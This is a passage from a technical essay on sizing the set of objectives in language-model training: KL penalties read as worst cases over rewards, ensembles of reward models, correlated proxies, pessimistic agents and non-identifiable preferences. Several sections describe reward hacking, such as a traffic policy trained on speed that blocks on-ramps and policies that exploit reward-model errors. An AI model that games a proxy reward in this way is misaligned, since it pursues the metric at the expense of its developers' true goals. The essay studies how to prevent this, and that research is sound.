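The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to the reference cannot be very selective. The second applies because the comparisons provide no information about answers that never appeared in them, so a policy can gain only by choosing among the answers that did, and N comparisons include at most 2N. The maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.5σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ.

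Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(aN). A slower increase wastes the data, and a faster one risks optimizing against errors in the fitted reward. With 10,000 comparisons and every answer relevant, K would be about 9, which is as selective as always giving one particular answer out of 10,000 equally likely ones.

This advice is far more conservative than the detection-error table implies. In the table, 100 times as much data shrinks the undetected weight error tenfold, so the policy can move ten times as far for the same error. Under Aouad and colleagues' bound, the same increase in data raises the possible gain by a fifth. The results differ because a linear reward lets data on short answers inform estimates for long ones, while independent rewards make data on one answer uninformative about any other.

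Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the slow rate. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on these labels and optimized against those models. Growth in proportion to the square root of the log of N explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gain, a better fit than growth in proportion to N or √N. Because the labels came from a model, some of them drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, the experiments leave out human bias. But they suggest that real reward models extrapolate less reliably than the linear formula assumes.

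The matching guarantee also depends on which pairs the labellers see. To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2N) answers, or 141 for 10,000 comparisons, and compare every one with every other. Ordinary preference data cover answers less evenly. If the reference policy gives a bad answer one time in 20, a policy that always gives it has a relative entropy of only 3, well within a limit of 9. Training could lead to that policy if the bad answer won its only comparison by luck. *Sail into the Headwind* concludes more generally that keeping the divergence from the initial model small is not enough caution. A limit on K can also be too strict. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training on a pessimistic reward without any penalty on K found high-quality policies far from the reference, which a penalty would have excluded.

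## Penalized language-model training as a worst case over rewards

Developers rarely set a hard limit on how far a policy may move from the reference policy. More often they charge a price for moving, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations as of 2026 include such a penalty. Let r(y) be the learned reward of output y, π(y) the chance that the system produces it, and π₀(y) the chance under the reference policy. Training then aims for

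max over π of { E_π[r] − λ · D(π‖π₀) }

A higher λ keeps the system closer to the reference policy. Although the formula contains only one reward function, the penalty equals the most that an imagined opponent could take away by lowering rewards. Every λ therefore implies a set of objectives, whether or not the developer had one in mind.

### From a penalty to an opponent

Suppose the opponent subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each output, where a negative amount raises the reward. For any policy π,

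λ · D(π‖π₀) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − λ( E_π₀[e^(Δ/λ)] − 1 ) }

To check this, set the derivative with respect to each Δ(y) to zero. That gives π(y) = π₀(y)e^(Δ(y)/λ), or

Δ*(y) = λ ln( π(y)/π₀(y) )

The expression in braces is concave in Δ, so this is its maximum. At Δ* the last bracket is zero, because the probabilities in π sum to one, and the first term equals λ times the relative entropy. Mathematicians call this a conjugate identity. Substituting it into the training objective turns the subtracted maximum into a minimum:

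max over π of min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + λ( E_π₀[e^(Δ/λ)] − 1 ) }

Ortega and Lee (2014) derived this game for a single decision in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) extended it to sequences of decisions and to other penalties in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. The opponent lowers the reward most for the outputs whose probability the policy has raised most.

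### The implied set

The opponent's charge can be replaced by a limit. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the same minimum results if the opponent pays nothing but must keep to reward changes that satisfy

E_π₀[e^(Δ/λ)] ≤ 1

The best choice Δ* meets this limit exactly. By the identity, no other change within the limit lowers the policy's average reward by more. Penalized training is therefore maxmin over the reward functions r − Δ in this set, and the penalized score is a guarantee. For every Δ in the set,

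E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] − λ · D(π‖π₀)

The set grows with λ, but the opponent can lower some rewards only by raising others, and can never lower the reference policy's average reward. This is because e^x is never less than 1 + x, so the limit implies that Δ averages zero or less under the reference policy. Using this set therefore assumes that the reference policy is at least as good as the learned reward implies. The opponent can lower the reward of a group of outputs with reference probability q by at most λ ln(1/q).

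The training objective does not determine this set uniquely. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study an older method that rewards a policy for being random and has no reference policy. Its set is limited to reward changes for which the sum of e^(Δ/λ) over outputs is at most 1. With three outputs and no reward change, the sum is 3, so the set excludes the learned reward, and the opponent can only raise rewards. Yet the bonus for randomness differs from a penalty measured from equal reference probabilities only by the constant λ ln 3, which does not affect which policy is best. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts from a set and derives the penalty, and it arrives at another set for the same penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this set is smaller.

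Eysenbach and Levine also give some physical evidence that randomness protects a policy when its environment changes. They trained two policies to push a puck to a goal, one with the bonus and one without, then added an obstacle. The policy without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the other used many routes and often got around it. They stress that this protection requires a fairly large weight on the bonus.

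### Three answers at two penalties

Suppose a system can give a short answer, a detailed one or a very long one, with learned rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = E_π₀[e^(r/λ)]

Putting π* into the formula for Δ* gives Δ*(y) = r(y) − λ ln Z, so the worst-case reward is

r(y) − Δ*(y) = λ ln Z

which is the same for every output. If one output still had a higher worst-case reward than the others, the policy could gain by producing it more often. Ortega and Lee compare this to a Nash equilibrium, in which players who mix between actions are indifferent among them.

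| Answer | Learned reward | Reference probability | Probability, λ = 2 | Reward cut, λ = 2 | Probability, λ = 0.5 | Reward cut, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 70% | 52% | −0.58 | 3% | −1.56 |
| Detailed | 1 | 25% | 31% | 0.42 | 8% | −0.56 |
| Very long | 3 | 5% | 17% | 2.42 | 89% | 1.44 |

At λ = 2, every answer has a worst-case reward of 0.58, and the relative entropy from the reference policy is 0.12. At λ = 0.5, every answer has a worst-case reward of 1.56, and the relative entropy is 2.37.

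Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove for a much wider class of objectives that the penalized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. This result, which they find striking, means little here, because all outputs score the same under that reward and so every policy is optimal. The same is true of their worst-case reward over many steps, because its terms cancel from one step to the next and every policy ends with the same total.

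The guarantee also fails for rewards outside the set. Suppose the very long answer is misleading and is really worth −5, while the other two rewards are right. The opponent would have to cut that answer's reward by 8, but it can cut the reward of an answer with a 5 percent reference probability by at most 6.0 at λ = 2 and 1.5 at λ = 0.5. The true average reward is then 0 for the reference policy, −0.5 for the policy trained at λ = 2 and −4.4 for the one trained at λ = 0.5. The larger penalty limits the damage, but not training would have been better.

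### Why λ is not θ

Multiplier preferences, which the household uses because it distrusts its income model, also combine relative entropy, an exponential and an opponent. However, θ sets the opponent's penalty for distorting probabilities that the household can't control, whereas λ sets the developer's penalty for changing the system's own probabilities. The next table applies both rules to the numbers above. For the household, the three answers become three levels of utility with probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent.

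| | Multiplier preferences | Penalized training |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent changes | Probabilities | Rewards |
| Value | −θ ln E_P[e^(−U/θ)] | λ ln E_π₀[e^(r/λ)] |
| Value when θ or λ is 2 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Value when θ or λ is 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| More caution requires | A lower θ | A higher λ |

Both values approach the plain average of 0.40 as their parameters grow. Ortega and Lee show that the two expressions are the same function with the sign of its parameter reversed. The household's value falls from 0.40 towards the worst outcome as θ falls, while the trained system's value rises towards the best outcome as λ falls. So a small θ means a large set of probability models, but a small λ means a small set of reward changes. Economists' advice to lower the parameter to be safe would therefore have the opposite effect in language-model training.

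### How developers choose λ

Recent papers mostly try a few penalty weights and keep the one with the best results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) rescales rewards to a common mean and standard deviation and trains with weights of 0.01 and 0.02. *AGPO* (2026) tries 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a mathematics model, which solves 77.2, 76.8 and 76.3 percent of a standard set of problems, respectively. It recommends zero, although long training without the penalty noticeably lowers performance. *iGRPO* (2026) also uses zero, to save computation. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) finds that removing the penalty changes average accuracy by less than one percentage point, raising it for two training methods and lowering it for a third.

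Other work finds that the penalty matters a lot. *Where to Look* (2026) trains models to move through a scene to a target viewpoint. Their success rate was 24.8 percent before reinforcement learning, 15.0 percent after training at λ = 0.05 and 9.4 percent at λ = 0.01. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps λ at 0.04 in one of its comparison methods because, without a penalty, errors increase during training when the reward comes only at the end of a task. But this penalty is relative to a recent version of the policy, not a fixed reference, so λ controls the size of each step and not the total distance.

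*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) deliberately replaces the reference policy at intervals with the latest trained policy, and finds that this works better than a fixed λ or one that shrinks over time. If each round reaches its optimum, five rounds at λ = 2 lead to the same policy as a single round at λ = 0.4. In that case, the published λ overstates how cautious the training is.

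These choices are based on test scores, stable training and computing costs, not on how much evidence supports the reward. A tiny λ is defensible when a program can check the answers, as in much mathematical training, because there is then little doubt about the reward. It is harder to defend when the reward comes from a few thousand human judgments. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs without any penalty and calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward but does not correct the reward.

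The effect of a λ of 0.01 also depends on the scale of the rewards and on how relative entropy is measured. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. If one developer penalizes the relative entropy of a whole answer and another penalizes the average per token, the same λ gives the second a penalty 500 times weaker when answers are 500 tokens long.

Aouad and colleagues' advice, that the allowed relative entropy K should grow like the log of the number of comparisons, does imply a λ. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, the best policy has

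K = σ²/(2λ²)

The K of about 9 for 10,000 comparisons then gives a λ of 0.23σ, and a million comparisons give 0.19σ. At 0.01σ, the formula gives a K of 5,000 and an average reward 100 standard deviations above the reference, which no real policy could reach. At such settings, the length of training probably limits the policy more than the penalty does. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a policy falls short of the best penalized score by exactly λ · D(π‖π*). The guarantee over the set still holds for a policy that falls short, but its worst-case rewards are no longer equal across outputs.

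### Can λ be a detectability level?

Detection-error probabilities can also be used to choose λ when the data are a system's outputs. Here the detection-error probability is the chance that a reader who knows both policies misjudges which one produced a sample of answers. In the example, it is 8 percent for a single answer at λ = 0.5. At λ = 2, it is 41 percent for one answer, and it takes about 30 answers to reduce it to 10 percent. A developer could therefore choose λ so that a reader of a given number of answers would err 10 percent of the time. But this would be a strange target, because the purpose of training is to change the system's behaviour. The household fears a model that is hard to detect because that model might be true. A policy that readers can easily tell from the reference may be better or worse than it.

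*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) suggests another reading of λ. Differential privacy means that changing one person's data barely changes the distribution of outputs. If that person's comparisons can move each reward by at most s, the formula for π* implies that the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^(2s/λ). With s = 0.1, this factor is 1.11 at λ = 2 and 1.49 at λ = 0.5. This reading also treats λ as a fact about outputs, since it limits what an output reveals about the reward function behind it.

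The worst-case reading fails for human values. The opponent's worst-case reward is equal for all three answers, so under the Bradley–Terry model it implies that labellers split evenly on every pair. The learned reward implies that they prefer the very long answer to the short one 95 percent of the time. Ten comparisons of that pair would distinguish the two reward functions with an error rate of about 3 percent at either λ. Changing λ only moves the worst-case reward that the three answers share, from 0.58 to 1.56, and comparisons depend only on differences in reward.

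The problem goes beyond the worst case. For any positive λ, any pattern of reward changes, however absurd, belongs to the set once all the rewards are raised by the same large enough amount. The set therefore allows every possible ranking of the answers, and no number of comparisons could show that it is too large or too small. The number of comparisons also does not appear in the limit.

### An opponent who has to fit the comparisons

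*Sail into the Headwind* gives its opponent a different charge. With L(r) for the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under reward r, its objective is

max over π of min over r of { L(r) + η( E_π[r] − E_π′[r] + τ · H_w(π) ) }

The opponent chooses the whole reward function and is penalized for fitting the comparisons badly. The baseline policy π′ has the same role as Zhu and colleagues' reference answer. H_w is a weighted entropy that rewards randomness, as in Eysenbach and Levine's method, but gives each output its own weight. With a weight of one over the answer's length, the error bound grows with the logarithm of the length instead of the length itself. *Sail into the Headwind* avoids relative entropy here because the resulting error bounds would grow with the distance between the reference policy and a better one.

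Here the size of the implied set does depend on data. The theorem sets η in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. For close calls, a rival reward that disagrees by d about the log-odds raises L by d²/8. If the policy moves M times as far as the compared answers differed, the rival lowers its reward by Md. Weighing this gain against the cost, the opponent chooses d = 4ηM. Writing η = c/√N and using the closed form for comparisons gives

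p = Φ(−cM)

The detection-error probability stays constant as data accumulate, as the economists' rule requires. The theorem does not fix the constant c, so a developer could choose it to give a p of 10 percent. For the policy that adds 2,000 words, M is 200 and c would be 0.0064. With an M of 400, the same c gives a p of 0.5 percent. A fixed c therefore implies different levels of doubt in different problems, as the household's θ does.

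The opponent corrects for only some unlucky comparisons. In the paper's three-answer example, the method still finds the best policy when a bad answer wins its only comparison. But if a good answer that the initial model favoured loses its only comparison, the method abandons it, as the usual methods do. To address this, the paper proposes letting labels change during training, so that the model keeps its initial preferences on pairs with few comparisons.

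The experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and two sets of comparisons, of about 7,000 and 61,000 pairs. On the smaller set, starting from a model with little prior training on human preferences, a standard method with the relative-entropy penalty won 18.5 percent of length-adjusted contests against GPT-4-Turbo. The version that combined an opponent with relative entropy won 18.3 percent, the version with weighted entropy 29.6 percent, and the version with changing labels 31.5 percent. On this measure, the opponent with relative entropy beat the standard method in only one of the four settings tested. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the entropy weights and the labels. The contests don't show whether the opponent's set was the right size.

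## Reward ensembles and correlated proxies: sets of objectives in experiments

A developer can also build a set of objectives directly, for example by training several reward models and seeking a policy that does acceptably well under all of them. Researchers have tried this on language models and simulated control problems. In these experiments a hidden reward function serves as the true objective, so the researchers can measure the benefits and drawbacks of caution.

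### Training against the lowest of several scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers disagree at about that rate. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seeds, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data.

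They compared three ways of scoring an answer with the five models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. When the system drew up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest score, ensembles beat single reward models by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting on the average eventually produced answers that the hidden judge rated worse, while selecting on either of the two cautious scores did not.

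Reinforcement learning was harder to protect. The cautious scores reduced the damage but removed it only when combined with a relative-entropy penalty of λ = 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, removing the damage required λ = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The rule takes the lowest score separately for each answer, so the worst case can combine scores from different models. If one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 3, a policy that gives each answer half the time averages 2 under either model, but the rule scores it 1. The implied set is therefore larger than the five models, much as a rectangular set is larger than the set it came from.

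The number of models determines the size of the set, and the researchers chose five. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below. By the formula for human comparisons, a rival reward function k standard errors from the fitted one has a detection-error probability p of Φ(−k/2). If the spread among the models equalled the standard error of the fit, five models would correspond to a p of 28 percent and twenty to 18 percent, and a p of 10 percent would take about 120 models. But the spread among models trained on identical data doesn't equal that standard error.

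### Errors that every model shares

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, maximum likelihood has one best set of weights, and training finds it from any seed. Five models trained from different seeds would then give the same scores, so the lowest score would equal the average and the ensemble would add no caution. Yet the fitted weight is still uncertain, with a standard error of 0.2 for the 10,000 comparisons in the earlier length example. Training each model on a different random resample of the comparisons would make the ensemble reflect this uncertainty, but Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because models trained on less predicted the labels worse.

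Resampling does not correct for biased labellers. If the labellers slightly favour long answers, as in the earlier example, every model learns to overvalue length, so even the lowest of the five scores is too high for a long answer.

Ensembles of neural networks help because networks trained from different seeds differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that training a policy on one reward model often brought no improvement under another reward model trained on the same data. Ensembles generalized better than single models, and did best when their members had different seeds from pretraining onwards, not only in the final fine-tuning. Some reward hacking still occurred because all the members made similar errors. Coste and colleagues had more success, perhaps because they flipped labels at random, which doesn't consistently push the models' errors in the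 same direction.

Reducing the memory and computing that ensembles need may make the problem worse. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes the use of several reward models because of these demands. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by using one shared network with several output layers and taking the lowest score. Members that share a network can differ in fewer ways. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that adapted more of the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers, which fits this explanation.

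A more recent test also gave ensembles only modest support. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained a language model against a small reward model and judged it with a much larger hidden one. Of the three methods compared, the ensemble raised the small model's score the most, from −0.29 to −0.17, but the hidden model's score the least, from 15.97 to 16.12. The other two methods, which limit the policy's distance from the reference policy, reached 16.32 and 16.51 on the hidden model.

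### Weighting caution by disagreement

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, their scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Much of that spread was a constant offset, which does not affect which answer scores higher. The variance of the score difference between a good and a bad answer averaged 2.37 on chat prompts but 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

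Even at 0.09, if the scores are log-odds, two such models disagree by about 0.42 on a typical pair, and roughly 150 close comparisons would tell them apart at a p of 10 percent. An ensemble can therefore include models that a little more labelling would rule out, and still miss the errors that all its members share.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the fitted rewards R equal the true rewards plus normal noise with covariance Σ. If d is the change in the probability of each answer, the estimated gain from that change has a standard deviation of

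s = √(dᵀΣd)

They define risk as the chance that training leaves the policy no better than the reference. They prove that, for small changes, a limit on s gives the lowest risk of any quadratic limit. The usual limit on relative entropy ignores how reliable each reward is.

Language-model training can't easily impose that limit, so they change the score instead. With independent errors, an answer's score becomes

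(R − c) / σ²

where σ² is the variance of its reward across the models and c is a weighted average for the prompt. An answer that is 2 above average with a variance of 4 scores 0.5, and one that is 1 above average with a variance of 0.5 scores 2. Subtracting a tenth of the variance, as in the penalty that Coste and colleagues proposed, gives 1.6 and 0.95, so the unreliable answer stays ahead.

The next table shows how often the trained policy did worse than the reference according to a hidden reward model. Both cautious methods used twenty reward models. The limit restricts how far the policy may move.

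| Language model | Limit | No allowance for disagreement | Variance subtracted | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.5 | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 8 | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.5 | 28% | 27% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8 | 64% | 62% | 5% |

The figures count how often training did harm and not how much it helped, so they leave open what the extra caution cost.

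Of the methods in these experiments, this one comes closest to the economists' p. Let g be the true gain from a change in the direction that training would take if it knew the true rewards. The risk is then

Φ(−g/s)

which is exactly the detection-error probability for two reward functions, one under which the change gains g and one under which it loses g, when the only evidence is one noisy set of fitted rewards. The developer still chooses the limit, but for small changes the limit affects only the length of the step and not the risk. In simulations with much larger changes the formula failed, predicting a risk of 3.5 percent for an ordinary limit where the measured risk was 9.9 percent.

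A developer could also use Σ to build a confidence set like the one for human comparisons. At a p of 10 percent, the worst-case gain over that set would be the estimated gain minus 2.56 × s. In practice, Σ comes from models that differ by seed, so it leaves out both label bias and sampling error.

### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Other researchers start from one imperfect reward, the proxy, and ask what the true reward could be. In a simulated road network, a designer who wants short commutes might reward average speed. Speed is correlated with short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained on speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps never move.

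Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by this relationship. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is r-correlated if

E_ref[ proxy × true ] = r, with r > 0

Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, the proxy and true rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches.

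The bound follows in a few lines. The proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder e that is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let g be the gain in average proxy reward when the policy moves from π₀ to π, and G the gain in true reward. The remainder can contribute at most √χ² to g, where

χ² = E_π₀[ (π/π₀ − 1)² ]

measures how far the policy has moved. So g ≤ rG + √((1 − r²)χ²), and therefore

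G ≥ ( g − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r

In problems with many steps, π and π₀ stand for how often each policy takes each action in each state. Limiting how much each action changes is not enough, because giving slightly less insulin at every step can push a diabetic patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy with a penalty proportional to √χ². The table gives the true reward in five test problems, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

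| Problem | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The last two columns show how much improvement caution prevented. The penalized policy achieved about 85 percent of the available improvement in the traffic and glucose problems, but only 11 percent in the pandemic problem, whose proxy leaves out the political damage from restrictions. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty weights and report the one with the highest true reward, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do.

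### Training against every correlated reward

Liu and colleagues optimize directly against the worst reward function with correlation r. The derivation runs the other way. Write the true reward as r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy's own gain already accounts for g² of the χ², so the remainder can lower the true reward by at most √(χ² − g²), and

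G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This guarantee is tighter than the one above, although both reach zero at the same r. The next table shows the tighter guarantee for the system from the previous section that gives a short, a detailed or a very long answer, using the policies trained at two values of λ. Gains are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Correlation r | Guaranteed gain, λ = 2 | Guaranteed gain, λ = 0.5 |
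|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | −1.09 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −1.82 |

A lower r means less trust in the proxy and favours the policy that stayed closer to the reference. But if the very long answer is really worth −5, the learned reward has a correlation of −0.56 with the true one, so no set of this kind includes the true reward. The definition assumes that the proxy is at least roughly right about the reference policy's normal behaviour.

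The set allows very low rewards for rare outputs. The opponent can lower the reward of an output with reference probability q by about √(1 − r²)/√q standard deviations, whereas under the entropy penalty its largest cut grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity. For an output that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 times, the cut can be about 44 standard deviations even when r is 0.9.

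Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the value with the best worst-case score. They concede that there is no principled way to choose r. The table shows which values gave more true reward than the reference policy. Glucose figures are again in thousands.

| Problem | Reference policy | Values of r that beat it | Value chosen | True reward at that value |
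|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | −750 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose | −79.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 8.24 |

Only 13 of the 36 settings beat the reference policy. Choosing r by the worst-case score is also slightly circular, since a higher r shrinks the set and raises the worst-case score of any policy with a positive proxy gain. In the glucose problem, this method led to r = 0.9, although r = 0.8 gave a much better true reward of −33.3.

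The losses at low r are odd, because a very cautious policy should stay close to the reference. The reference policy scores exactly 0 on the worst-case criterion because it has not moved. Every policy that Liu and colleagues trained against the full set in these four problems scored below 0, from −0.72 to tens of thousands below, so by their own criterion, not training would have been better each time. This suggests that training did not find the maxmin policy, perhaps because it relies on a second network's estimate of how far the policy has moved. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about the right size of the set than they appear to be from the table.

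The maxmin policies earned more true reward than the original penalty method in the pandemic and glucose problems and less in the other three, where the penalty method's weight had again been tuned on the true reward. When Liu and colleagues narrowed the set to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the true reward rose from −750 to −675 in traffic and from −11.0 to −9.9 in the pandemic problem. The advantage shrank when they judged the policy by features missing from the proxy.

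They do suggest estimating r from a sample of outputs whose true rewards are known. Suppose 100 such outputs show a correlation of 0.7. By the usual approximation for correlations, the detection error probability p between true values of 0.54 and 0.7 is 10 percent, so a cautious developer would use 0.54. With 10,000 outputs, the developer would use 0.69. More data makes the estimate of r more precise but doesn't shrink the set of all rewards with a correlation of 0.7, whereas the economists' set shrinks towards the baseline. The labelled outputs would also rule out many rewards within the set, but estimating r alone discards that information.

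### A set that covers a share of belief

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use Bayesian probabilities to decide how many world-models an agent's set should include. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive, and the agent updates the models' probabilities as evidence arrives. It then adds models to the set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the set.

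The designer chooses β. If four models have probabilities of 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent, a β of 0.8 includes two of them and a β of 0.95 includes three. Since a pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, it can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. It tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent would in the worst case, and always does so when the worst-case reward is zero.

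Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less. They also prove a safety result. Take any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The chance that the agent never causes it without the mentor having done so first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The constant c is the relative probability of a second model, identical to the true one except that all reward stops for good once E happens. Until E happens, both models predict the same things, so evidence never changes their relative probability. As long as β is high enough to keep the second model in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

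β may have to be very close to 1. If c·w is 0.01, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 90 percent guarantee requires 0.999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. The agent is also impossible to compute except for very simple collections of models, so nobody has measured how much performance it loses by being cautious. The only theoretical guarantee is that its shortfall relative to the mentor disappears in the long run.

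In simple cases β can be translated into a detection-error probability. At a p of 10 percent, the evidence was 27 to 1 against the postwar consumer's worst-case model. If she had considered only that model and the baseline, and thought them equally likely beforehand, the worst case would now have a probability of 3.6 percent, and a β of 0.97 would keep it in the set.

β has a clear advantage over p when there are more unknowns. With 20 weights, a set sized at a p of 10 percent almost never contained the true reward function. A set that covers 95 percent of belief contains it about 95 percent of the time for any number of weights, if the initial probabilities are sound. But Hansen and Sargent wanted to spare the decision maker from having to supply those probabilities.

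The safety result also depends on the initial probabilities. Until an event E happens, no test can tell the true model from one in which reward stops after E, so their detection-error probability stays at 50 percent however long the record is. A set sized by p alone would have to include such a model for every event that has never happened. Every new action is such an event under some description, so the agent could do nothing new without the mentor. Cohen and Hutter avoid this only because the initial probabilities make most of these models too unlikely to enter the set.

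## Objectives that the same behaviour fits: where the method gives no size

A set sized by the detection-error probability p shrinks only if its members predict different data. Objectives often fail this condition, because two different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1 for every sample, so the economists' rule keeps both in the set however long the record is.

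### A preference and its opposite

To infer what people want from what they do, an observer needs a theory of how they get from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such a theory a planner. It takes a reward function and returns behaviour. A planner and a reward function explain a person if together they produce what the person does. They prove that any reward function can be part of an explanation of any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and return the observed behaviour regardless.

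A more troubling case is a person with the opposite wants. Someone who always picks the option that R scores highest behaves exactly like someone who always picks the option that −R scores lowest. The same is true of labellers who make mistakes. If we add to the Bradley–Terry choice model a factor b for how strongly reward drives choice, it becomes

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(r₁ − r₂)))

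This probability stays the same if b and both rewards change sign. A labeller who picks the longer answer 73 percent of the time may like length and usually choose the answer they prefer, or dislike length and usually choose against their preference. Even a million comparisons would be equally probable under both explanations.

If a set contains both R and −R, no policy can guarantee an average reward above zero. A policy with an average reward of v under R has −v under −R, so its guaranteed value is −|v|. Maximising the guaranteed value therefore favours the action whose score is closest to zero. In the factory example, the delivery reward gives 10 for rushing across the floor and 0 for standing still, so the robot stands still. A designer could have expressed the same preference as 0 for rushing and −10 for standing still, and then the robot would rush.

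Minimax regret doesn't depend on the zero of the reward scale, but it does little better. Let M be the highest average reward that any policy can get under R, and m the lowest. A policy that gets v has a regret of M − v under R and v − m under −R. These add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so one of them is at least half of that. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, in the set of all reward functions within fixed bounds, some reward function gives any policy at least half the largest regret a policy could have.

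Putting probabilities on the reward functions helps only if the designer can narrow those probabilities down. Turner proves that the worst expected regret over all probability distributions on a set of reward functions equals the worst regret over the set, because one of the distributions puts all its weight on the worst reward function.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation and its opposite are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are simpler than any sensible one, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to behave as they do, or that they want, at each moment, exactly the action they take. A sensible explanation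 is longer because it has to record how people go wrong, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

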